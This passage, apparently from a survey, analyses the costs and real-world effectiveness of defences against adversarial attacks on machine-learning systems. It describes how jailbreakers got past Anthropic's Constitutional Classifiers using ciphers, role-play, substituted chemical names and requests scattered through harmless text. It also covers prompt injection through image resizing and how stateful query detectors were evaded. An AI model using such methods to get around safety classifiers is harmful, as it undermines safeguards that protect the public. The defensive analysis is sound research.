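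Better training methods have reduced the loss of accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of two robust models with the same architecture and size on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The 2022 model classified 75.3% of the photographs correctly, and 38.8% under AutoAttack. The 2024 model scored 79.1% and 53.1%.

### Training

Adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training, mostly because it has to generate attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this in units of one forward pass, the computation needed to run the network once. Ordinary training takes about three units. Generating the attacks takes 20, because each of the ten PGD steps uses one unit to run the network and another to find the gradient for the image. Computing the loss on the original and altered images and updating the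 weights takes about six more, and the measured total is 27.

By the same count, training with a one-step attack would take about five units, less than twice the computation of ordinary training. *SORA* (2026) proposes a one-step method and compares it with an earlier one, N-FGSM. On a set of medical images, a small network trained with SORA reached 84.88% ordinary accuracy and 35.54% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 74.86% and 1.90%. One-step training can save most of the computation, but it can fail almost completely, and a developer has to test for this failure with a stronger attack.

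Meyers (2025) found in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that attackers often have a computing advantage over defenders. The thesis also reports that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy, so making a model robust does not always require spending more on hardware.

### Delay

An adversarially trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, but an ensemble adds delay unless its members run in parallel on extra hardware. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one image classifier took half a second to process 100 images on a powerful graphics card, or 5 milliseconds each. At that speed, seven such networks run in sequence would take 35 milliseconds per image. A vehicle camera that records 30 frames a second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds, so the ensemble would fall behind even before the car starts to plan its response.

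The next table compares the camera's interval with the time that input cleaning takes. The timings come from *Keep It Real*, *DRIFT* (2025), *DBLP* (2025) and *NADD* (2026), which used different hardware and settings, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Time per image | Frames recorded meanwhile | Timing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT, a fast filter | 0.0004 s | Less than 1 | *DRIFT* |
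| CRDR, image compression | 0.015 s | Less than 1 | *Keep It Real* |
| DBLP, shortened diffusion | 0.2 s | 6 | *DBLP* |
| NADD, 10 diffusion steps | 1.2 s | 36 | *NADD* |
| DiffPure, least noise | 5.5 s | 166 | *DRIFT* |
| DiffPure, most noise | 17.1 s | 512 | *DRIFT* |
| NADD, 200 diffusion steps | 24.7 s | 741 | *NADD* |
| Lee and Kim's diffusion method | Over 36 s | Over 1,080 | *Keep It Real* |

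DiffPure's shortest run takes about 5.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 77 metres. Papers in this field use words like "fast" loosely. *DBLP* describes 0.2 seconds as real-time, and *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) calls its addition "lightweight", although it adds five seconds per ImageNet photograph. Randomized smoothing is also slow, since it classifies hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of every input.

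The compression method and a classifier together take about 20 milliseconds, which is short enough to run between two frames. The method's accuracy under a ten-step attack was 35.88%, slightly below DiffPure's 38.71%, but its accuracy without an attack was 61.72%, well below DiffPure's 75.48%. The DiffPure figures come from an earlier paper, so the comparison is approximate. DRIFT is faster than both. Its speed is easy to check, but the evidence for its robustness comes from its own designers, as it did for many defences that later failed.

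A service that checks uploaded photographs has no 33-millisecond limit, but it still has to pay for the computation. For 10 million photographs a day, DiffPure at its fastest setting would need about 640 graphics cards running continuously. The classifier from *Keep It Real* could process the same photographs on one card in 14 hours.

### Attacks that cause delay

An attacker may try to delay a system's answer rather than make it wrong. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys such attacks. Many object detectors first propose a large number of overlapping boxes, then compare them to remove duplicates. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so an image that produces ten times as many boxes can require about a hundred times as many comparisons. The detector may eventually remove every false box the attack created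 and give the right answer, but too late, and a monitor that checks only accuracy won't detect the delay. Similarly, one innocuous-looking prompt can reportedly make a reasoning language model write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers.

A defence against wrong answers can make these attacks easier. In an invented example, a car's vision system takes 20 milliseconds per frame, including 3 for comparing boxes. To push the total past 33 milliseconds, an attacker must make the comparison take more than five times as long. If a defence adds 10 milliseconds to every frame, the comparison only has to take slightly more than twice as long.

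Gu and colleagues recommend a work budget, a cap on how much data may enter a computationally intensive stage. Capping the boxes that the detector finally reports would come too late, because by then it has already made the comparisons. The cap is hard to set because a crowded street contains many objects, and a low cap could discard a pedestrian. The harm from a missed deadline also depends on what the car does without a fresh result, for example whether it can slow down safely.

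### Fifty thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and one in 100,000 is hostile. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate requests.

| | Hostile requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | About 50,000 |
| Let through | 5 | About 9,950,000 |

The detector makes 95 correct flags and about 50,000 wrong ones, so about 0.2% of its flags are right. In general, if h is the hostile share of requests, t the share of attacks the detector catches and f its false-positive rate:

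share of flags that are right = h·t / (h·t + (1 − h)·f)

For half the flags to be right, the two terms in the denominator must be equal. This gives f = h·t / (1 − h), or 0.00095%, which is one false alarm in about 105,000 harmless requests. The detector's false-positive rate would have to be about 526 times lower. Even if it caught all 100 attacks, only 0.2% of its flags would be right at its current false-positive rate.

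A high share of attacks in the test data hides the problem, as it did in the tests of Android malware detectors. If half the requests were hostile, 99.5% of this detector's flags would be correct, but that would fall to 66% if only 1% of requests were hostile.

The effect of false alarms depends on what the service does with flagged requests. If an analyst spent two minutes on each, the service would need more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. If the service blocked flagged requests automatically, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would be wrongly refused about once every ten days. Passing flagged requests to a second detector would be cheaper than having analysts review them all. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90 attacks and 250 harmless requests would still be flagged, so 27% of them would be attacks.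 But two detectors trained on similar examples tend to make some of the same mistakes.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the drawbacks of one safeguard for its Claude models, along with the results of public attacks on it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a safeguard based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each kind, and the researchers produced more by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's message. The other scores the answer after every token and can stop it at any point, so users can start reading before the whole answer has been checked.

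The defence was mainly meant to prevent universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found a strategy that got all ten questions answered. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

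Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also reports tests of a redesigned version with smaller classifiers. On about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the earlier version, so they don't show how well the redesigned one resists human attackers.

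A public demonstration of Anthropic's classifiers in February 2025 gave better evidence. Over seven days, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. Successful participants used ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for the names of chemicals. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether their answers were detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

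The software developer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks because a strategy that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly every step of a complex process. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, which gives a 0.6% chance of ten detailed answers in a row. The model treats the steps as independent and equally hard. An attacker who already knows five of the steps, or can look them up, would have an 8% chance of getting detailed answers on the other five, so Willison's objection is partly justified.

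*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Attackers had got past the first version by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by making the model answer in a code that looked harmless unless read with the question. The new classifier therefore reads the question and answer together. This takes more computation, so the researchers put a lighter check in front of it. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes as it writes. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then used both to decide. Their errors were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, which made the second check more useful.

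In the next table, a high-risk success means one attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Computation, first version = 100 | High-risk successes | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
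| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests, but the drop is only about a third when measured from the rebuilt first version, which refused 0.073%. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the final version scored real traffic without blocking anything. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would refuse about 5,000 of them. Legitimate chemists and biologists probably receive more than their share of these refusals. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in false positives on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless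 scientific requests than the classifiers did.

The gain in robustness is less certain, because the final version's rate is based on a single success. Assuming that attempts are independent, a test of this length would produce at most one success about half the time if the final version were no better than the two-stage version without the probe, and about 12% of the time if it were no better than the first version. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version, but experts outside the bounty programme put in substantial effort and used automated tools to find some for the earlier two-stage version.

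Successful attackers also get a less capable model. Two of the disguises reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who only wants to cause delay could send harmless requests that trip the probe, since each one makes the second, more compute-intensive classifier run.

### When is a robust model worth its cost?

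Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, recommend that most companies not build robust models for now. Their argument is a decision rule, in which a defence is worth having if the likelihood of an attack times the loss avoided is greater than the cost. For a classifier, the rule can take this form:

p · Cₐ · (A − z) > (1 − p) · Cₙ · z + D

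Here p is the share of inputs that are attacks, Cₐ is the loss from a successful attack, and Cₙ is the loss from an ordinary error. A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is how much lower the robust model's accuracy is, and D is the robust model's extra training and running cost per input. The rule assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate under attack as on ordinary inputs.

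If both kinds of error are equally harmful and D is zero, the rule reduces to p·A > z. For a model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, the robust version can lose at most 0.95 points. Few published models come close to the 94.05% accuracy this requires.

The assumption about attacks favours the robust model. In Bunzel's comparison, the average ImageNet model had 73.12% accuracy on ordinary photographs but 46.69% under attack. If 46.69% replaces A − z, the accuracy loss is 8.52 percentage points and one input in 100,000 is hostile, a successful attack must do over 18,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error for the robust model to be worth using. This holds even if training and running the model cost nothing extra. A mislabelled holiday photograph would not do that much harm, but a fraudulent $20,000 transfer would if an ordinary error cost $1.

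By contrast, Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the normal computation, far above the ninefold increase per iteration that Bartoldson and colleagues measured. A lower D strengthens the case for robust models but doesn't restore the lost accuracy.

The case against robust models is largely that other measures reduce p more cheaply. A company can require a registered account or a credit card, add hand-written rules, or retrain the model often enough that an attack stops working before it becomes profitable. In one Chinese case, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past the face recognition in a government tax system and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have had users register in person and then given them cryptographic keys, so that the system relied much less on face recognition. They also argue that attackers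 with enough access for a white-box attack usually have simpler options. For instance, someone who can secretly alter a patient's scan could alter the written diagnosis instead.

They make exceptions for governments, banks, and suppliers whose models end up inside other companies' products. Among the known attacks they review is the bypass of Cylance's antivirus product. They consider robust methods one of the few workable remedies in that case, because anyone could buy the product and examine it at home. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies fix weaknesses that are easier to exploit, so they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

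The rule is sound, but most of the likelihoods Raff and colleagues put into it are their own judgements. In the peer-reviewed version, published in 2025, they give the low likelihood of many attacks as a main reason not to adopt robustness defences. The evidence on real attackers shows that public records are a weak basis for estimating that likelihood.

### Very large losses

A low likelihood is a poor reason to do without a defence if one attack could be disastrous. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year, stops 90% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, and protects against a loss of $1 billion (again, invented figures). It pays for itself if the yearly probability of such an attack is above:

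$1 million / (0.9 × $1 billion) = 0.11%, or about one in 900

A company can't tell which side of that line it is on from ten years without an attack. If the probability of an attack were 25% a year, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing none in ten years. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's predictions to put an upper limit on p. If reviewers checked 300,000 requests and found no attack, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 was hostile. The service with 10 million requests a day could still receive up to 100 attacks daily, and this limit assumes that the reviewers would recognise an attack.

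A company in this position can work out the break-even probability of an attack and ask whether it has good reason to believe the true probability is lower. Few could say with confidence that it is below one in 900. Reducing the safeguard's cost makes the decision easier, because the break-even probability falls in proportion. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to computation and the second added about 1%, so the safeguard is now justified at a much lower likelihood of attack.

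The 90% figure is also uncertain. If it came from a static attack set and the safeguard stopped only 5% of attackers who adapt, the break-even probability would be one in 50. The likelihood of an attack can also change quickly, because a large reward attracts attackers and the first to succeed may share the method. Even if the odds were in its favour, a company might not survive a $1 billion loss, and expected values don't account for that.

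Limiting the loss from an attack avoids some of this uncertainty. If the tax system had required a second person to approve payments above a certain total, the fraudsters would probably have obtained less than $77 million, whether or not the face-recognition model was robust.

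## Does a result about a model hold for the whole product?

A result about a model often doesn't hold for the whole product, and it can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. In a product, other software prepares the model's input and decides what to do with its output. This software can stop an attack that fools the model, or let an attack succeed even though the model makes no mistake.

In a car that reads traffic signs, a camera captures the scene and software resizes each frame to suit the model. The model outputs a sign label with a confidence score, and the software discards labels that score below a threshold. The software may store the sign for a while and compare it with other information before the car responds, for example by displaying a speed limit. Most robustness papers report model-level measurements, which test only the model, while a system-level measurement covers everything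 from the camera to the car's response.

### Capture, resizing and compression

Attackers control every pixel of a file they upload, but to target a camera they have to change the scene itself, and the angle, distance and lighting alter what the model receives. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and found that attackers could not change pixels directly on many of them. When the input was video, physical attacks came close to their goal in some frames and lost their effect in others. The researchers suggest treating this inconsistency as a possible sign of an attack.

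Resizing can blur away a small change to an image, but it can also make an attack possible. Suppose a product shrinks a photograph from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 256 × 256 by keeping one pixel from every block of sixteen. An attacker who changes only those pixels, 6.25% of the original, controls the whole picture the model receives, while a person looking at the original sees mostly unchanged pixels. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack by Xiao and co-authors on this step of an object-recognition system. The model correctly labelled the picture it received, but the preprocessing had changed what the picture showed.

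Adversarial training can't prevent this, because the model receives an ordinary picture and reads it correctly. Changing the resizing method can help. If the software averages all sixteen pixels in a block, one altered pixel contributes only a sixteenth of the result. In a product built on a language model, the resized picture could contain written instructions, so the same flaw could allow a prompt injection that the user never sees.

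Companies also often compress a model before release, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster. Suppose a model computes 0.36a − 0.24b from two inputs and answers "yes" if the result is above zero. Rounding the weights to one decimal place gives 0.4a − 0.2b. For a = 1 and b = 1, both versions answer "yes", but the smallest L-infinity change that reaches the boundary rises from 0.20 to 0.33, so compression makes this input harder to attack. For a = 0.6 and b = 1, the original answers "no" but the compressed version answers "yes", even though no attacker has changed the input.

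Meyers found that low-precision hardware can improve a real model's robustness. But a score or certificate for the original weights doesn't apply to the compressed ones, so a developer has to test the version that customers will use. If the compressed model also rounds its intermediate results, it can mask gradients, and the developer then needs to test it with the same methods that broke the rounding defences.

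### Transfer attacks on cloud services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They used their own substitute models to alter 200 photographs of ten kinds of object, applying 180 combinations of model, training method and attack to each photograph, which produced 36,000 images.

Deciding whether an attack had worked was harder than in the laboratory, because a commercial service returns several labels from its own vocabulary. For a photograph of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. Mao and colleagues matched the labels to their ten classes by hand. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon, or below 10% for the other two services, and counted an attack as successful if no correct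 label remained.

The middle column of the table averages most of the combinations. For the last column, the researchers randomly raised or lowered every colour value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and tried new random patterns until one fooled their own model.

| Service | Images misclassified, average | Images misclassified, random noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 39.1% |
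| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition (Amazon) | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun (Alibaba) | 6.4% | 25.4% |

An attacker who chose a combination at random could expect roughly the average. It is low for a single image, but five independent attempts, each with a 23.2% chance of causing an error, would produce at least one error 73% of the time.

Attacks that are strong in the laboratory did worse here. The one-step attack behind the panda picture was one of the two best, while attacks that search for the smallest possible change were among the worst. Success depended closely on the L2 norm of the change and much less on its L-infinity norm. This fits the success of random noise, which changes every value by the full amount and so has a large L2 norm. But noise of 0.1 is more than six times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, and it may simply make some photographs harder to recognise.

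Mao and colleagues advise against using these figures to rank the companies, because the results depend on the ten classes, the thresholds and how the labels were matched. On a second task, classifying faces as male or female, Alibaba's service made more errors than Amazon's, although the two had been about equally robust on objects. The services may also have changed in the more than four years since the paper appeared.

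### Three published attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks could hide signs from cars on sale in the United States. They presented the study at NDSS 2025, a leading computer-security conference. They listed five car models from 2023 and 2024, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but did not reveal which four they tested.

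The researchers chose RP₂, SIB and FTE, the three attacks that had already hidden physical signs from models other than the ones used to create them. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. Each attack produces a pattern to print on stickers and attach to a sign. They made each pattern twice, using a different public detection model each time, for six versions per sign.

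Car 1 recognised only stop signs, cars 3 and 4 only speed limits, and car 2 both. That made five pairs of car and sign, and six versions of the attack on each pair gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove each car past each sign three times at 5 miles an hour, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars recognised every unaltered sign.

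| Attack | Success on other models in the original paper | Combinations that hid the sign from a car, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two hid the stop sign from car 2 every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the highest published success rate and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but it failed against all four cars here. RP₂ had the lowest published success rate, yet one version worked reliably on car 2.

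One product was much more vulnerable than the average of 6.67% suggests. Car 2 missed the stop sign in all six runs with the two successful patterns, and Wang and colleagues reported this to its manufacturer. They don't know why, but they mention that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms. Raising the score at which the car acts on a detection reduces false alarms, but it also makes a real sign easier to hide. If a sign scores 0.8, an attacker has to lower its score by at least 0.3 when the threshold is 0.5, but by only 0.1 when the threshold is 0.7.

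The other results don't prove that the cars are safe from these attacks. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail in all three runs about a third of the time. More runs would have been difficult, because testing one car took over two hours and the light had to stay similar. The low speed may also have made hiding the sign harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles an hour but less than four seconds at 30, so the test cars had much longer than usual to recognise the sign.

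Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted all sales of the five brands on their list, although they had tested only one model from each of four of those brands. Different models from the same brand may use different systems, so the claim is too strong.

### How a car's memory changes the odds

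Part of the drop from 51.6% to 6.67% may come from what each figure measures. The original papers counted the video frames in which a model missed the sign. A driver sees only what the car displays, and a car can display a sign that its camera no longer detects.

To test this, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, and then drove the car past where it had been 20 to 60 seconds later. In every run, cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. Ordinary tracking software keeps an object in memory for about three seconds.

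An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every chance the car gets to detect it. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. If there are n independent chances and the attack works with probability p at each:

Hiding a sign succeeds with probability pⁿ

Faking a sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has 20 independent chances to detect a sign during an approach, an attack that works 90% of the time at each chance hides the sign in only 12% of approaches, because it has to work every time. An attack that fakes a sign has to work only once, so a 10% success rate at each chance is enough to fake one in 88% of approaches. A defence therefore has to work at every chance to prevent faking, but only once per approach to prevent hiding.

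The result depends heavily on n, the number of chances the car gets to detect a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in 2.2 seconds. That gives it about two chances if it needs a full second to remember a sign, or about 45 if a single frame is enough and the camera records 20 frames a second. Wang and colleagues use two to five chances in their main illustration. With five chances, the 90% attack hides a sign 59% of the time and the 10% attack fakes one 41% of the time.

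Real frames are not independent. Neighbouring frames show the sign from nearly the same distance and angle and in the same light, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. Suppose glare makes an attack fail throughout one approach in ten, and it works in every frame of the other nine. It works in 90% of frames and hides the sign in 90% of approaches, but the formula for hiding gives 12%. Similarly, an attack that works throughout one approach in ten and never in the others fakes a sign in 10% of approaches, but the formula for faking gives 88%. The two formulas therefore tend to make hiding look too hard and faking too easy.

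The chance of success also changes with distance. The next table shows the share of frames in which each attack hid a stop sign from the academic model used to make it. For the last row, Wang and colleagues calculated how often the attack would hide the sign from a car with memory, averaged over several speeds and memory times.

| Distance from the sign | RP₂ | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
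| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average of all distances | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach, car with memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

The FTE attack fails in 97% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so a car with memory will almost certainly detect the sign there, however well the attack works at other distances. When the researchers tried the attacks on six other academic models, their average success rate fell from 39.1% of frames to 12.6% with memory, fairly close to the 6.67% on real cars.

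Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks also failed on car 1, which showed no sign of it. Memory also can't explain why two patterns worked on car 2, which does remember stop signs. Those patterns must have worked at nearly every chance during a slow approach. Success apparently depended much more on how well the pattern suited the car than on luck in single frames.

Memory can also change which attack works better. SIB has one version that hides a sign and another that fakes one. Against the model it was made on, the hiding version worked in about three times as many frames as the faking version. With memory, the estimated success rate is 87.6% for faking a sign and 45.1% for hiding one. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding on the commercial cars, so they did not confirm the high figure for faking on a product. But Evtimov and colleagues cite a demonstration in which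 projected images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings made a vehicle stop or leave its lane.

### A 2019 test on a real car

An earlier experiment looks much more favourable to the attacker. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed-limit signs so that a car would read a different number. About 40% of the printed signs fooled a commercial system, and those signs worked on almost every lap of a test track, at 30 to 70 kilometres an hour and in changing light. The researchers worked for Harman International, a supplier of car technology.

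The researchers chose the printed signs from about 1,500 they had generated. They displayed these on a television and pointed a camera at them from various angles and distances. They kept roughly 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of views, then chose some of those by hand to print. Even if they had printed all 100 and 40% had worked, that would be 40 signs, less than 3% of the original 1,500, though some of the rejected signs might also have worked.

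The two studies also counted successes differently. The car sometimes ignored an altered sign completely, and Morgulis and colleagues counted this as a failed attack because ignoring a suspicious sign is a sensible response. Wang and colleagues treated making a car ignore an altered stop sign as the attacker's goal. Morgulis's team did count it as a success when some signs made the recognition system freeze for about a minute. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this, because a classifier always returns a label.

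The 6.67% measures how well published attacks work without tuning on an unfamiliar car. The 40% is a better guide to what an attacker can achieve by discarding weak signs beforehand. Such an attacker could also rehearse on a car of the same model, then use only the signs that worked.

### Facebook's four layers

A car's memory affects how it uses a model's outputs. A large online service can stop an attacker before any input reaches the model. Apruzzese and colleagues, including a researcher from Facebook's owner, Meta, describe four layers that a spammer has to get past to post a banned picture on Facebook.

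The automation layer looks for bots and scripts, so it blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time. The access layer checks whether the posting account is fake or stolen. The activity layer looks for behaviour that differs from an ordinary user's, such as unusually fast posting or odd connections to other people. Only the application layer examines the content, with the kind of classifier that most research papers attack. Facebook regards this layer as the last line of defence.

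An attack that always fools the classifier may still get little spam past the other layers. Suppose each of the four layers stops 70% of spam and the layers make their mistakes independently (the figures are invented). Together they let through 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If an attacker fools the classifier every time, the other three let through 0.3³, or 2.7%, so the attack success rate is 100% against the model but only 2.7% against the system. Likewise, the high success rates against Model Armor may overstate the risk to a product that has other protections.

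Layers give less protection when the same trick defeats several of them. A hijacked account with a long history may pass both the access and activity layers, and the advertisers on Chinese platforms used many such accounts. Apruzzese and colleagues don't report how much spam each Facebook layer stops, and they warn that complexity doesn't make a system unbeatable. The phishing detector in their own study combined several classifiers, but blurred logos still caused errors.

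The layers also make it harder for an attacker to learn from failure. In a typical black-box test, the attacker submits an image and immediately sees the classifier's output. On Facebook, a spammer whose post disappears doesn't know whether the picture, the account or the speed of posting was the cause. A separate response step may ban the account, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from bots) or do nothing for a while. The same post can get different responses at different times. One layer's result can also affect another layer, for example by lowering the number of posts a suspicious account can make.

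To find the cause, the spammer would have to vary one thing at a time over many posts and accounts, which gives the automation and activity layers more to detect. But Facebook can't hide whether a post is still up, because spam has to be visible to other people to work and the spammer can check from another account.

### Detectors that watch for repeated queries

A black-box attacker usually has to submit many slightly different copies of an image to find out which changes help. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting this search instead of judging each image alone. Their detector records each account's queries, compares every new image with the 50 most similar earlier ones, and bans the account if the new image is too close to them on average.

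An attacker can evade the ban by opening more accounts. Blacklight, a later detector, therefore keeps one record of queries from all accounts and rejects similar queries without banning anyone. It clears the record once a day. Its designers calculated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

Chen and colleagues had also proposed evading such detectors with query blinding, in which the attacker rotates, shifts or otherwise changes each copy so that the copies look less alike. This didn't work against Blacklight in the original tests, where every attack failed. Large changes hid the similarity but also spoiled the information the attacker needed.

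In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) broke Blacklight and three other detectors by learning from the rejections. Their attack adds random noise to an image and submits several copies. It tries stronger noise if the service rejects too many copies, and weaker noise if the service accepts enough. Each round halves the range of possible strengths, so ten rounds narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The attacker then uses the weakest noise that usually gets through, and replaces any copy that the service still rejects. The attack chooses the size of its steps towards the wrong answer in the same way.

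Feng and colleagues added this method to six known black-box attacks. For each detector, the success rate of the best attack rose from close to 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, using a number of queries the researchers considered practical. The detectors stayed on throughout, and the attacker didn't need to know which one was in use. The researchers also tried several changes to the detectors, but the success rate stayed high. The detectors' original tests, like those of the early image defences, had used attacks that weren't designed for the defence being tested.

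A stricter detector would force the attacker to make the queries less similar to each other. But it could also flag more ordinary users, who send similar images when, for example, they take several photographs of the same scene or retry a failed upload. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these detectors and shows how the limits relate to the false-positive rate. Designers had usually chosen the similarity threshold by trial and error.

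Feng's attack needs a clear signal that the service has rejected a query. Late or inconsistent responses, like Facebook's, would probably slow the search, but paying customers of an image-recognition service expect prompt and consistent answers. Transfer attacks avoid these detectors because the attacker may send the service only one image.

Evtimov and colleagues had found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component and all the model's weights. They recommended cutting off users who submit several wrong inputs, and cited the detector by Chen and colleagues as an example. Their finding is still a good reason to limit attempts. Feng's results show only that similarity between queries is an unreliable way to recognise those attempts.

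### Mistakes in the code between models

Extra components can also add weaknesses. When Evtimov and colleagues attacked the deployed systems, they often succeeded because of the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate would not have corrected these errors. In one kind of failure, a model that should have stopped an invalid input passed it to the next model, which wasn't designed to handle anything like it. The researchers don't name the systems or count the flaws, so we can't tell from their paper how common such errors are elsewhere.

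A product can be fooled even when every model in it is right. Suppose a banking app uses one model to check that a photograph contains a living person and another to check that it contains the customer's face. The app runs the first check on the largest face but accepts a match with any face for the second. A thief takes a photograph of himself holding up a small portrait of the customer. The first model correctly finds a living person, the second correctly finds the customer, and the app lets the thief in. Adversarial training of both models would not stop this attack, but requiring both checks to use the same face would.

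## What happened to image cloaks released to the public?

Image cloaks add small changes to pictures so that face-recognition systems or image generators misread them. Their main weakness is that someone who has posted a cloaked picture can't change the copies other people have already saved, whereas a company that finds a flaw in its product can usually change the model or the code around it. Researchers have found ways around four prominent cloaks, Fawkes, LowKey, Glaze and Nightshade, and several of these methods need only software that anyone can download.

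Image cloaks reverse the usual roles, since the person who alters the image is the defender and the company or forger who collects it is the attacker.

### How the cloaks work

Fawkes (July 2020) and LowKey (January 2021) are meant to protect people from face-recognition companies that collect photographs from the web. A typical system turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and stores it with a name. When it receives a new photograph, it returns the name stored with the closest embedding. People who use Fawkes or LowKey alter the photographs they post so that the system stores a misleading embedding, because they can't alter the ones a stalker or a security camera takes.

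Suppose, for simplicity, that each embedding is a single number. Unaltered photographs of Ana have an embedding of 2, and the system has stored Ben at 5. Ana has cloaked all her pictures, so the system has stored her at 12. A new, unaltered photograph of her is 10 away from her own entry but only 3 away from Ben's, so the system identifies her as Ben. If a friend posts one unaltered picture of Ana, the system also stores her at 2 and will recognise her.

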